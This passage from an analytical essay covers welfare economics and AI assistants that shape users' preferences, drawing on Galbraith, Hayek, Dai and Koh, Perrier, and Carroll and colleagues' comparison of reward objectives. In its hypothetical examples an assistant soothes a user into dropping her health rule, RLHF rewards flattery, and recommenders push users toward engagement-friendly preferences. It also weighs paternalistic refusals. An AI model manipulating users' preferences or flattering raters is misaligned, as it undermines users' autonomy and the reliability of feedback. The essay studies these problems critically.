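Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences, partly because choices are easier to observe than how well a life is going. This makes most sense if the preferences existed before anyone set out to satisfy them. The debate about preferences that did not exist beforehand began with consumer goods such as breakfast cereal and detergent.

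### Galbraith's demons

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. Finding him these things would be worthwhile, however odd the passion. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

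Galbraith therefore objects to crediting production with meeting wants that production created, not to strange wants or even wants with an immoral origin. Production can create wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising. He calls this the dependence effect. His formal conclusion is only that we can no longer assume a society that produces more is better off, because it may simply have more wants to meet.

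Suppose a woman has ten wants and eight of them are satisfied. A provider gives her five new wants and satisfies them all. She now has 13 satisfied wants instead of eight, and the satisfied share has risen from 80 to 87 per cent, but two wants are still unmet. Her welfare has improved greatly if it is measured by the number of satisfied wants, but hasn't changed if it is measured by the number of unmet ones.

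Galbraith also makes the bolder claim that wants advertisers can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food. This doesn't follow, because a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and want treatment only after reading a leaflet.

### Hayek's reply, and the case of a single provider

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agrees that we would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thinks our only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from one another. Nobody felt a need for novels before they existed, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools even employ writers to give children a taste for literature. He argues that if a want lost its importance because supply came first, literature and music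 would have little value.

That is a good answer to Galbraith's claim about urgency. Hayek also argues that no single producer has the power to determine what consumers want. Each producer tries to shape their wants, but so do its rivals, and the consumer can choose among all their offers. Even a consumer under pressure from only one producer, Hayek adds, would soon follow the much more powerful example of the people around her. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

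Neither argument fully settles the case of a provider that profits from a want it has created. A music teacher also earns money from a love of the piano that she has taught, so the profit doesn't make the want worthless. But Hayek's examples involve whole fields with many suppliers. No single author gave him his taste for novels and was then paid for every novel he read. OpenAI was closer to that position with the users who wanted GPT-4o back, since no other company could supply it.

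Hayek's second argument depends on rival producers and on other people's example, and an AI provider can weaken both. An assistant that recommends one product also describes the competing ones. Other people's example protects a consumer only if they have been under different influences, and her neighbours may use the same assistant. But this influence still falls well short of determining what people choose. Even when chatbots tried to sell sponsored books, nearly two in five readers chose something else. Hayek doesn't say how much control a producer would need for Galbraith's argument to have some merit.

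I think Hayek is right that a want can be well worth satisfying even if its supplier created it, but Galbraith is also right that satisfying the want can't show that it was worth satisfying. If we only counted satisfied wants, we couldn't distinguish Hayek's pleasure in Austen from the daily dose in Parfit's drug case.

### Two ways to score an advertisement

Economists who study advertising have expressed this dispute mathematically. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models advertisements that raise what people will pay for a product without telling them anything about it. A buyer's surplus is what the product is worth to her minus its price. Ex-ante welfare measures that surplus by her preferences before the advertising, and ex-post welfare measures it by her preferences afterwards. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman drew the same distinction in 1978.

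The ex-ante score fits Galbraith's view that advertising can lead people to buy what they don't really prefer. The ex-post score fits a view that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended in 1993. They treat an advertisement as a complementary good, which makes the product more enjoyable, as good loudspeakers do for a recording. On their view, a buyer who pays more because of the advertisement also enjoys the product more.

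In Dai and Koh's main example, a single seller faces consumers who each want at most one unit. Before any advertising, the most that each consumer would pay varies evenly across consumers from 0 to 1. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of them buy, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at a price of 1/2, when half the consumers buy. Their gains range from 0 to 1/2 and average 1/4, so total consumer surplus is 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8.

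Now suppose the seller can raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. With the costs in the example, the seller does best by adding 1/7 and charging 4/7. A consumer who valued the product at 1/2 now values it at 9/14 and buys it for 8/14. Her gain is:

$$\text{ex ante: } \frac{1}{2}-\frac{4}{7}=-\frac{1}{14}, \qquad \text{ex post: } \left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{7}\right)-\frac{4}{7}=+\frac{1}{14}$$

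If the top valuation were $14, she would have paid $8 for something worth $7 to her last month and $9 to her today. Her choice can't show which score is right, because she buys it either way. Dai and Koh note that the uncertainty may be partly factual, about whether advertising deceives people or makes them happier, and partly moral.

### What targeting adds

An AI provider can also decide whom to persuade and by how much. In Dai and Koh's model, a designer who can do this raises a middle group's willingness to pay exactly to the price and leaves other consumers alone, if the aim is to increase profit, ex-ante surplus or a mix of the two. Raising willingness to pay above the price costs more and sells nothing extra, and the least interested people cost the most to persuade. The prices below are Dai and Koh's, and the other figures follow from their assumptions. Surplus excludes advertising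 costs.

| Advertising | Price | Consumers who buy (%) | Surplus, ex ante | Surplus, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Uniform, for the seller | 0.57 | 57 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Targeted, for the seller | 0.82 | 82 | −0.189 | 0.016 |
| Targeted, for consumers (ex ante) | 0.27 | 94 | 0.248 | 0.269 |

A seller who raises the price normally loses customers. Here, targeted advertising persuades them to stay, so the seller can charge 0.82 and still sell to more people than before. A woman who valued the product at 0.2 now pays 0.82 for it. She loses 0.62 by her earlier preferences but breaks even by her later ones, because the advertising made her only just willing to pay. The ex-post score therefore does not count her loss. It still falls sharply overall, because people who would have bought the product anyway now pay much more. So anyone who judges welfare by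 the shaped preferences also has a reason to object to this plan.

Consumers as a group can gain from manipulation if the designer aims to benefit them. The fourth plan creates enough extra demand at a low price that the seller earns as much from 94 per cent of consumers at 0.27 as from half of them at 0.50. Someone who values the product at 0.9 saves 0.23, but someone who valued it at 0.1 before the advertising pays 0.27 and loses 0.17 by her earlier preferences. Dai and Koh call such plans "necessarily regressive" because they help keen buyers at the expense of those the advertising had to persuade.

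The case for benevolent manipulation gets weaker if the designer can also choose what consumers learn about the product. Dai and Koh prove that a designer who cared only about ex-ante surplus would then use information alone, although the proof assumes information costs nothing and the designer can control it precisely. A seller would instead hide how well the product suits each person and raise everyone's valuation. In the example, all consumers would expect a value of 1/2, the advertising would raise it to 3/4, and everyone would buy at a price of 3/4. Judged by their earlier preferences, they would lose an average of 1/4 each.

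If a regulator bans targeting, the seller in the example goes back to uniform advertising, which is less harmful but still leaves consumers worse off, ex ante, than no advertising. A tax on advertising can also reduce the harm, but it can't make consumers better off than they would be without advertising. Dai and Koh find that a more complicated rule can, by letting the seller target only a certain middle group and capping how far the seller may raise that group's valuations. If the regulator sets these limits correctly, the seller's best choice is a low price, about 0.27 in the example.

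To write such a rule, the regulator would need to know what people would have paid before the advertising reached them. Dai and Koh present the rule as a benchmark and accept that information and politics would constrain any real version. If people have used an assistant for years, there may be no record of those earlier valuations.

### Improvements that run in a circle

Both scores compare one "before" with one "after", but a provider may change a person many times. Judging each change by the preferences she has when it happens fails if a series of changes, each an improvement by her preferences at the time, can bring her back to where she started. A provider could then charge her a dollar for each change, leaving her poorer and otherwise unchanged.

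In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if they lean toward whatever a person already has. Roughly, someone who prefers B to A while she has A must still prefer B once she has it. He shows that if preferences are adaptive, then under further assumptions a series of improvements never leads back to where it started. An economist could therefore call the series progress even if the person's tastes changed along the way.

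With only two options, the reasoning is short. To go in a circle, she would have to prefer B while she had A, and A while she had B, which the condition forbids. With three options, the condition isn't enough on its own. Suppose a woman's preferences depend on how she currently spends her evenings:

| What she has now | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz club | Recordings | Jazz club | Podcasts |
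| Recordings | Podcasts | Recordings | Jazz club |
| Podcasts | Jazz club | Podcasts | Recordings |

She moves from the club to recordings, then to podcasts, then back to the club. She wants each move beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, so each one passes both the ex-ante and the ex-post test, yet she ends up where she began. Von Weizsäcker's further assumptions have to rule out cases like this. Whether real people meet those assumptions is an empirical question, and someone who gets bored with whatever she has fails even the basic condition.

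The result also concerns tastes that respond to a person's own circumstances. A provider that can change her tastes directly has more freedom. It can advertise recordings to her in the spring and the club in the autumn, and charge her for each switch.

More seriously, a chain can avoid circles and still lead somewhere bad. Preferences may drift steadily toward whatever is cheapest to supply, with each step seeming a small improvement. Two chains can also start from the same place and end in different places, with the person content at the end of either, and knowing that neither chain is circular doesn't help us choose between them.

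### What the welfare theorems need

The first welfare theorem, economists' best-known formal argument for markets, has the same weak point. According to the theorem, a competitive market with a price for everything that matters reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The proof starts from the fact that if a person could afford something she liked better, she would have bought it. An outcome that was better for someone and worse for nobody would therefore cost more in total than what people have now, and the economy can't produce anything worth more at those prices.

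"Better off" here means better by a person's own preferences. Suppose Ann has pears and wants apples, while Ben has apples and wants pears. They can trade, or a provider can persuade Ann to prefer pears and Ben to prefer apples, so that each keeps the fruit they have. Both outcomes are efficient, since no further trade would help either of them.

Elija Perrier restates the welfare theorems for an economy with highly capable AI in two papers with the same main title. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) adds explicit conditions to the first theorem. The most relevant here is that nobody can unilaterally manipulate the autonomy, beliefs or preference formation of anyone whose welfare counts, unless prices compensate for the manipulation or institutions govern it. Another condition is that an AI system buying on someone's behalf must share that person's aims or face costs that make it choose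 as if it did.

The proof doesn't use the condition on manipulation. Its steps are standard, and Perrier describes each person's welfare by a fixed function, so people's preferences can't change during the argument. The condition matters when we interpret the result, because without it the function that people maximise may not measure their welfare. But assuming the condition comes close to assuming that the problem has already been solved. Perrier presents the theorem partly as a diagnostic tool, and claims only that when the condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the outcome is efficient, though it still may be.

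Perrier suggests that a corrective charge on manipulation could restore the condition, as a pollution tax does for factory smoke. To set the charge, a regulator would have to decide how much harm the manipulation did, which depends on whether the person's earlier or later preferences count. In Dai and Koh's example, the harm to the buyer who pays 4/7 is 1/14 by her earlier preferences, which would justify a charge, and minus 1/14 by her later ones, which would justify a subsidy.

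Market prices can also stop reflecting what people want when their preferences stay the same but AI agents shop for them imperfectly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent's mistakes can leave its owner with the wrong goods and distort prices for everyone. The price distortion disappears in large markets if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that share one provider may well not meet these conditions. If 10,000 agents independently misjudge a product's value by a dollar in either direction, their average error will typically be about a cent. If they all share a bias of ten cents, the average error stays at ten cents however many agents there are.

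The second welfare theorem concerns fairness. Under suitable conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome it chooses by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In the companion paper, Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs in an economy with superintelligent AI. The condition on manipulation applies to the period after people receive their transfers and before they trade. Suppose a government gives a poor family $500, expecting them to spend it on heating, and an AI assistant then persuades them to prefer credits for a game. The outcome differs from the one the government planned, even though prices and incomes are the same.

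Perrier exempts changes that come from people's own learning or from public information, and any influence that leaves the planned purchase as their best choice. Any other influence defeats the government's plan almost by definition, because a family that now prefers something else they can afford won't choose the planned purchase. The condition also ignores anything that happened before the plan began. A provider could spend ten years shaping the family's wants beforehand without violating the condition, since the plan takes those wants as they are when it begins.

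### Judging by opportunity instead

These difficulties have led some economists to stop measuring welfare by satisfied preferences. Ruan would instead count lasting contributions to people's capability to flourish, and would not let gains in one area, such as entertainment, make up for falling below a critical threshold in another, such as health. This approach still requires someone to choose the areas and thresholds.

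The British economist Robert Sugden doesn't want anyone to have that job. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he starts from evidence that people's preferences often change with context and may not be consistent. He asks what opportunities people have, rather than which of their preferences are real. In his view, it is good for someone to be able to get whatever she might turn out to want, on terms that others willingly accept. She doesn't have to justify her choices or make them consistent.

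This standard removes a provider's reward for changing people. A system scored on satisfaction could gain by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but his conversion adds nothing to a score that counts what he is able to choose. The standard can also produce a clear ranking where the two welfare scores disagree. In Dai and Koh's example, a price of 0.82 gives everyone less opportunity than a price of 0.50, and a price of 0.27 gives everyone more.

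But it does so by ignoring what happened to the people the advertising persuaded. About a fifth of consumers buy at 0.27 although the product was worth less than that to them before the advertising. By Sugden's standard, they have only used an opportunity they were free to refuse. Some readers will think this shows proper respect for adults, but it gives no grounds for criticizing a provider that persuades people to make bad choices while keeping every good one available.

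The standard is weakest when the provider also designs the menu. In the experiment with sponsored books, everyone had the same catalogue, so a strict comparison of opportunities would show no difference between the search engine and the persuasive chatbot, even though far more people chose a sponsored book with the chatbot. We could count a book as an opportunity only if the reader has a realistic chance of finding it, but then we would have to measure her attention and knowledge, both of which the provider influences.

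Menus are also hard to compare. One menu clearly offers more than another if it contains everything on the other and something else. Suppose an assistant stops listing the jazz club and adds 50 new playlists. Neither menu contains the other, so this test can't rank them, and counting the options would favour the new menu. Menus can also shrink without the provider removing anything. If the assistant's suggestions keep enough people at home, the club may close, and then nobody has it as an option.

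Opportunity is a more useful test when other people can also suggest options. A jazz lover whose assistant never mentions the club can still see a poster or hear about it from a friend. If she gets all her suggestions from the assistant, she can ask it for tickets only if she already knows the club exists.

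## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Sugden's standard doesn't require deciding which preferences to satisfy, but an assistant whose user gives it two conflicting instructions has to choose which one to follow.

In the earlier example, Alice told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food for the sake of her health, then later told it to order some. Waiting a night can rule out a passing impulse, but if she repeats the request every morning for a week, the assistant still has to choose between her earlier rule and her current request.

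Carroll and colleagues also describe a darker version, in which the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is genuinely satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the rule. She could ask to drop the rule in the same words in both versions.

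Invented scores make the proposed standards easier to compare. Resolved Alice wants to keep the rule, and relaxed Alice wants to drop it.

| | Healthy dinner | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved Alice | 5 | −10 |
| Relaxed Alice | −2 | 10 |

Suppose that a single fast-food dinner, served with some soothing words, turns resolved Alice into relaxed Alice for good.

### Her preferences now, at the end or at the start

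If the assistant scores each dinner by what Alice wants at the time (real-time reward), ten healthy dinners earn 50 points. Soothing her earns −10 for the first dinner and a combined 90 for the other nine. That total of 80 is higher, so the assistant has the same incentive to change people as in Bob's case.

Another option is to score all the dinners by what she wants at the end. This has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But under this final reward, soothing her earns 100 points, because relaxed Alice also judges the first dinner, which resolved Alice hated. Soothing her scores higher even if there is only one dinner, by 10 points to 5, whereas under real-time reward it scores higher only if there are at least five.

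Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides information from her can therefore earn her approval.

Initial reward scores every dinner by Alice's preferences at the start, so healthy dinners earn 50 points and fast food loses 100. This protects her resolve to eat healthily, but it can also freeze her preferences. It raises the charge of paternalism too, because the assistant refuses to order an adult the dinner she asks for.

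One reply to the charge of paternalism is that Alice made the rule herself. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who know they won't keep to their own plans and ask someone else to enforce them. Carroll and colleagues compare the assistant to such an enforcer, and add that an AI can commit to carrying out a plan more credibly than a person can. But they note that in this research it is clear what the person ought to do, as when a smoker is trying to quit. Alice's case may not stay clear. If her doctor tells her that diet no longer matters and she wants to drop the rule, an assistant that keeps refusing is being paternalistic, because it is enforcing a preference she no longer holds.

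### The preferences she would have had anyway

To avoid freezing Alice's preferences, the assistant could go by those she would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward. The assistant can't raise its score by making her easier to please, because the score doesn't depend on what she actually comes to want.

Suppose that, without the assistant, there is a probability *p* that Alice would have relaxed by a given dinner. Each possible Alice then counts in proportion to her probability, and fast food scores higher than a healthy dinner when

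$$-10(1-p) + 10p > 5(1-p) - 2p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

Any standard based on what a person would do without help works against people who want help to do better than that. Alice, for example, asked for help with her diet because she expected to give it up. If six in ten people like her give up their diets by spring, then under such a standard the assistant should start ordering fast food in spring.

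Constrained real-time reward is stricter. It lets the assistant serve whatever Alice wants at each moment, but only if her preferences still develop as they would have without the assistant. The assistant couldn't even remind her why she made the rule if the reminder would keep her resolved for longer. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that met this standard was to do nothing.

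### What a better-informed Alice would want

Perhaps one version of Alice deserves more authority than the others, such as a calm Alice who knows all the medical facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind in writing about AI. Under it, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole, but it can also be applied to one person. In moral philosophy, Roderick Firth had proposed in 1952 that we judge things as an "ideal observer" who knows and perceives everything would judge them.

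If an idealised Alice learns that her illness doesn't respond to diet, she can drop the rule, and the assistant should follow her new preference. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider informed preferences a partial solution. They work when people change by learning facts or discovering what they enjoy, because the later preferences are then better informed. But people also drift, adapt to bad surroundings or deliberately take up a new way of life, and these changes don't necessarily leave them better informed. Alice could know every medical fact and still have to decide how many years of life she would give up to eat the food she enjoys.

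Nobody can put Alice in the ideal condition and ask her what she wants, so the provider would have to estimate the answer. This makes the charge of paternalism harder to answer than it was for the rule she made herself, because the provider can tell her that she would agree if she knew more, and she has no way to prove it wrong. The charge is much weaker if the assistant uses only corrections that she can check. For example, it could show her the test results and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, it is acting on a preference she actually holds.

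### Changes that no version of her would reject

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require anyone to pick the right Alice. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here *EU* with the subscript θ is the expected total score of a policy π when the person in condition θ judges all of it. The policy of doing nothing is π with the subscript "noop". Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of her without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD.

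Suppose that Alice makes toast if the assistant does nothing, and that both versions of her score toast at 1. A healthy dinner fails the test because relaxed Alice gives it −2, and fast food fails because resolved Alice gives it −10. A good bean burger would pass because resolved Alice gives it 3 and relaxed Alice gives it 4. The standard can therefore lead the assistant to look for options that settle the disagreement.

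It can also permit an assistant to influence a person's preferences. In an example from the paper's appendix, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career.

The weakness is that every possible version of a person has a veto. If the assistant could turn Alice into someone who hates beans, that version of her can block the bean burger even if she never comes to exist. The more ways an assistant has to change people, the more versions of them it must satisfy before it may act. Doing nothing is always allowed, although it may be what Alice least wanted when she asked for help.

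The table lists all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, with the main failure they found for each.

| Objective | Preferences that score the system | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can freeze her wants, or pursue a goal she now hates |
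| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that path, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Can still influence her in one step, and limits what the system can do |
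| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of her | Someone has to choose, and the system can still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

They tried these objectives on five small examples, including Bob, Diana and the clickbait case, and marked each resulting policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. The marks are their own judgements, which they invite readers to dispute. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD were the only objectives that never produced a policy marked undesirable, mainly because their policies left people alone.

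This comparison shows that each of eight rules goes wrong or is too cautious somewhere, but it doesn't prove that every possible rule must, and a ninth might do better. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it. The mathematics could therefore express the right rule, if there is one, but it can't be used to determine which rule is right.

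They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count. A friend of Alice's would probably do so too, but the friend knows her well and deals with one request at a time, while a company has to train an assistant to handle millions of such requests.

### Parfit's two cases and Pettigrew's weights

Two cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) show why it doesn't help to always go by the preferences a person holds at one chosen moment. One is an unhappy poet, and the other is an addict with a guaranteed supply of his drug. Under real-time reward, which uses current preferences, the poet avoids a life he would hate, but the addiction counts as good. Under initial reward, which uses the preferences a person started with, the addiction counts as bad if the person wasn't addicted at the start, but the poet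 has to keep writing poetry for as long as the system runs.

The poet's ambition may still count after he stops wanting to be a poet, because some desires are meant to hold even after the person stops feeling them. Many desires do lapse with the feeling. Someone who plans to go swimming tomorrow, for example, usually means to go only if she still feels like it. But Alice made her rule for the evenings when she would no longer want to follow it, so her later wish to break it can't by itself show that the rule no longer applies.

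According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit thought it impossible in practice to judge a life without regard to time, because people always judge from some point within it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes instead to combine these points of view by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of what they value. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting.

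The arithmetic for Alice is the same as before, except that *p* is now the weight relaxed Alice should have, instead of how likely she was to appear anyway. A healthy dinner wins by 2.2 to −2 if relaxed Alice has 40 per cent of the weight, and fast food wins by 2 to 0.8 if she has 60 per cent.

This gives every self a say but no veto, though the result depends on the weights and on how strongly each self states her preferences. If relaxed Alice doubled all her scores, fast food would win once she had 38 per cent of the weight instead of 56. The weights may also change over time. If Alice gives her relaxed self 40 per cent in the morning and 60 per cent in the evening, she will make the rule every morning and cancel it every evening. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem of inconsistent plans, and also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the weight a person gives her future selves from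 what she wants now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a person is more than a collection of moments. Alice has to live one life that includes both selves, so her relaxed self isn't a stranger with a competing claim.

A provider could also influence the weights by convincing Alice that she has been too hard on her future self, without making her like fast food any more than she already does.

Pettigrew has also suggested a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them: the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This was a reply to the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. By their test, the assistant that soothed Alice did nothing wrong, but Pettigrew argues that an illegitimate nudge can distort the later judgement. ParetoUD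 extends the requirement of approval before and after from one nudge to a long series of actions. Pettigrew's test is less strict, however, because it is based on the person's overall judgement, which already gives some weight to her other selves. Resolved Alice could dislike a change and still approve of it for the sake of the woman she expects to become.

### Wanting to want something else

People judge the cases of Bob and Diana differently even though the scores are identical, so their judgments must depend on something the scores don't measure. It could be how the person feels about the change itself.

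Alice's rule suggests that she has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. She may like fast food and wish that she didn't, or at least wish that the craving didn't decide what she eats. The economist David George based an account of welfare on meta-preferences long before Franklin, Ashton and colleagues called for research on them. In Carroll and colleagues' summary of his account, meta-preferences change less often than ordinary preferences. If only the ordinary preferences have changed, we can use the unchanged meta-preferences to judge the change.

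The assistant could therefore ask Alice whether she is glad that she wants fast food again. If she says she wishes she didn't, it has a reason to refuse based on what she thinks now. That reason answers the charge of paternalism better than an instruction she gave last year.

The soothed Alice would give a different answer, because the assistant changed both kinds of preference at once. She wants the burger and no longer thinks she shouldn't. George's account can't be used to judge such a case, because it works only when preferences about preferences stay the same while the others change. A provider that profits from use also has a reason to change both, because people who regret how much they use a product may restrict their use, as most participants with the time-limit tool did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

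Asking whether she approves of how her meta-preferences changed raises the same problem one level higher. The assistant could always go by the meta-preferences she had at the start, but that would freeze those instead of her taste in food. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that every attempt to repair preferences in this way relies on judgements from outside them. To exclude choices made under addiction, for example, someone has to decide what counts as addiction.

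### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Whether a changed preference should count could also depend on how it changed. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes in them seem problematic and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes, such as by manipulating people, nor prevent legitimate ones.

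Alice could come to want the same burger in several ways. A new test might show that diet makes no difference to her illness. After a year of refusing invitations, she might decide that eating out with friends matters more than a small gain in health. Or the assistant might play down the risks because satisfied users keep using it. Most people would accept the first two changes and object to the third, although relaxed Alice may give the same scores in all three cases.

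Ammann appeals to self-determination in her preliminary account of legitimacy, but grants that this doesn't settle every case. It doesn't settle the original story about Alice, who freely made the rule and later freely asked to drop it.

A provider can't change the history of Alice's preferences as easily as it can change the preferences themselves. If the assistant understated a risk in March, its statement is still false in June, even if she has become happy. But the provider can affect how much time she has to reflect, whom else she talks to, and what she regards as fair persuasion. If she has taken the assistant's advice for ten years, she may no longer be able to tell its reassurances from her own thinking.

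Someone also has to decide which changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think it's obvious how to do this. The same difficulty arises outside AI, where people disagree about whether a religious upbringing or a clever advertisement respects self-determination, even when they know exactly what happened.

### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that work with people over long periods. In their view, preferences come from deeper values and norms, and when a person's preferences change or conflict, the preferences alone can't settle which of them should count. They propose judging an AI system by the standards that suit its role. A system with one task should meet the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant would still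 have to learn what its user likes, but it would use that information to do its job well rather than treat it as a score to maximise.

Their ideal assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision instead of trying to optimise her life. It understands the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

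With Alice, such an assistant would probably ask what had changed, remind her why she made the rule, and tell her anything relevant she didn't know. It is less clear whether it should then order the burger out of respect for her autonomy or refuse out of respect for the value behind the rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give definitive criteria and that society will have to decide on them collectively. Their paper surveys many alternatives to preferences and doesn't claim a decisive argument for any of them.

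They also argue that much training already works this way. The people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it, so their ratings are evidence of how well it meets a standard. But OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, who didn't have to apply any standard. And in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better, so asking raters about quality doesn't stop flattery from affecting their ratings.

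Critics might see these role standards as paternalistic, since other people would decide when Alice's assistant may refuse her. A partial defence is that a refusal governs only the conduct of whoever refuses. An accountant who won't file a false return isn't telling the client how to live, and Alice can still phone the restaurant herself. This defence weakens as assistants take over more of what people do. If every restaurant took orders only through assistants that followed the same rule, a refusal would come close to a ban.

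The provider can also influence these standards. People form their idea of a good assistant partly from the assistants they have used, and those who have only used obliging ones may think that a good assistant never objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to help negotiate its standards. That offers some protection, unless they all formed their expectations from the same product.

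### Values with the reasons attached

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts with how AI systems represent what people care about. A preference ranking records that someone put her career before her relationships, but not whether she did so from ambition or under social pressure. Written principles, such as the constitutions some developers give their models, can state reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that people can write them without deciding what a value is or how values fit together.

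One proposal is to build "thick" models of value, which would represent values and norms in a structured way, along with their justifications. Such a model should separate what most people would recognise as values, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. It should also distinguish a change in preferences that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. In one illustration of the proposal, an assistant helping someone with her health works out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

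This could help in Alice's case. Suppose she made her rule because she wanted the energy to keep up with her grandchildren. A burger with them on a Friday may serve that value, while a burger alone every night would not. The assistant could then treat her rule and her request as two attempts to live by the same value and help her find an exception that fits. If she made the rule because she feared an early death, the Friday burger might be harder to justify.

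Edelman and colleagues say their approach doesn't impose a single vision of a good life, but treating a craving as less than a value is itself a judgement about how to live, and a gourmet might reasonably dispute it. Relying on what most people recognise as a value also works poorly for someone with unusual values. The danger of paternalism is smaller if Alice supplies the reasons herself and can correct the assistant when it misreads them.

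Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so nobody knows how well an assistant could use them with real people. An assistant can also influence a person's reasons as well as her preferences. If it spends years telling Alice that vitality means feeling relaxed, she may come to agree. It could still show her what she wrote when she made the rule and ask which of those reasons she now rejects, and why. She might answer that her doctor had cleared her, which she could confirm by phone, or only that she now worries less.

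## How systems and rules could limit the shaping of preferences

Designers can limit how much an assistant changes Alice's preferences without first deciding which of them should count. They can forecast the change before release, stop rewarding the system for causing it, or measure it in real users afterwards. But they still need a baseline for how her preferences would have changed without the system, so some of the disagreement about standards remains.

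### Forecasting preference shifts before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe how a company could estimate a new recommender's effect on its users before any of them meets it. The method has four steps:

1. Learn from logs. A neural network reads the lists of items a user has seen and what she chose from each, and estimates her current preferences. Nobody can check this estimate directly, so training uses it to predict her next choice and corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
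2. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a simulated user a list, the network predicts what she picks, and both go into her history. Many repetitions show where users' preferences would probably go.
3. Define safe shifts. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would happen if a recommender picked items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural preference shift.
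4. Penalise the rest. The recommender earns points for how much the user values each item now, and also for how much she would have valued it with her initial preferences and with her natural ones.

Suppose a recommender has changed a user's preferences so that she now values an item at 10. She would have valued it at −8 with her initial preferences and at −6 with her natural ones. An ordinary recommender scores the item at 10, but a penalised one adds the three values and scores it at −4. The penalised recommender would rank an item that she values at 3 in all three cases higher, because its score is 9.

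Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be offered. Some preferences made these users choose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users toward those preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved most users to the same small region of possible preferences. One that considered only the next choice did this too, but less strongly. For each recommender, the table shows how users' choices scored under each of the three sets of preferences.

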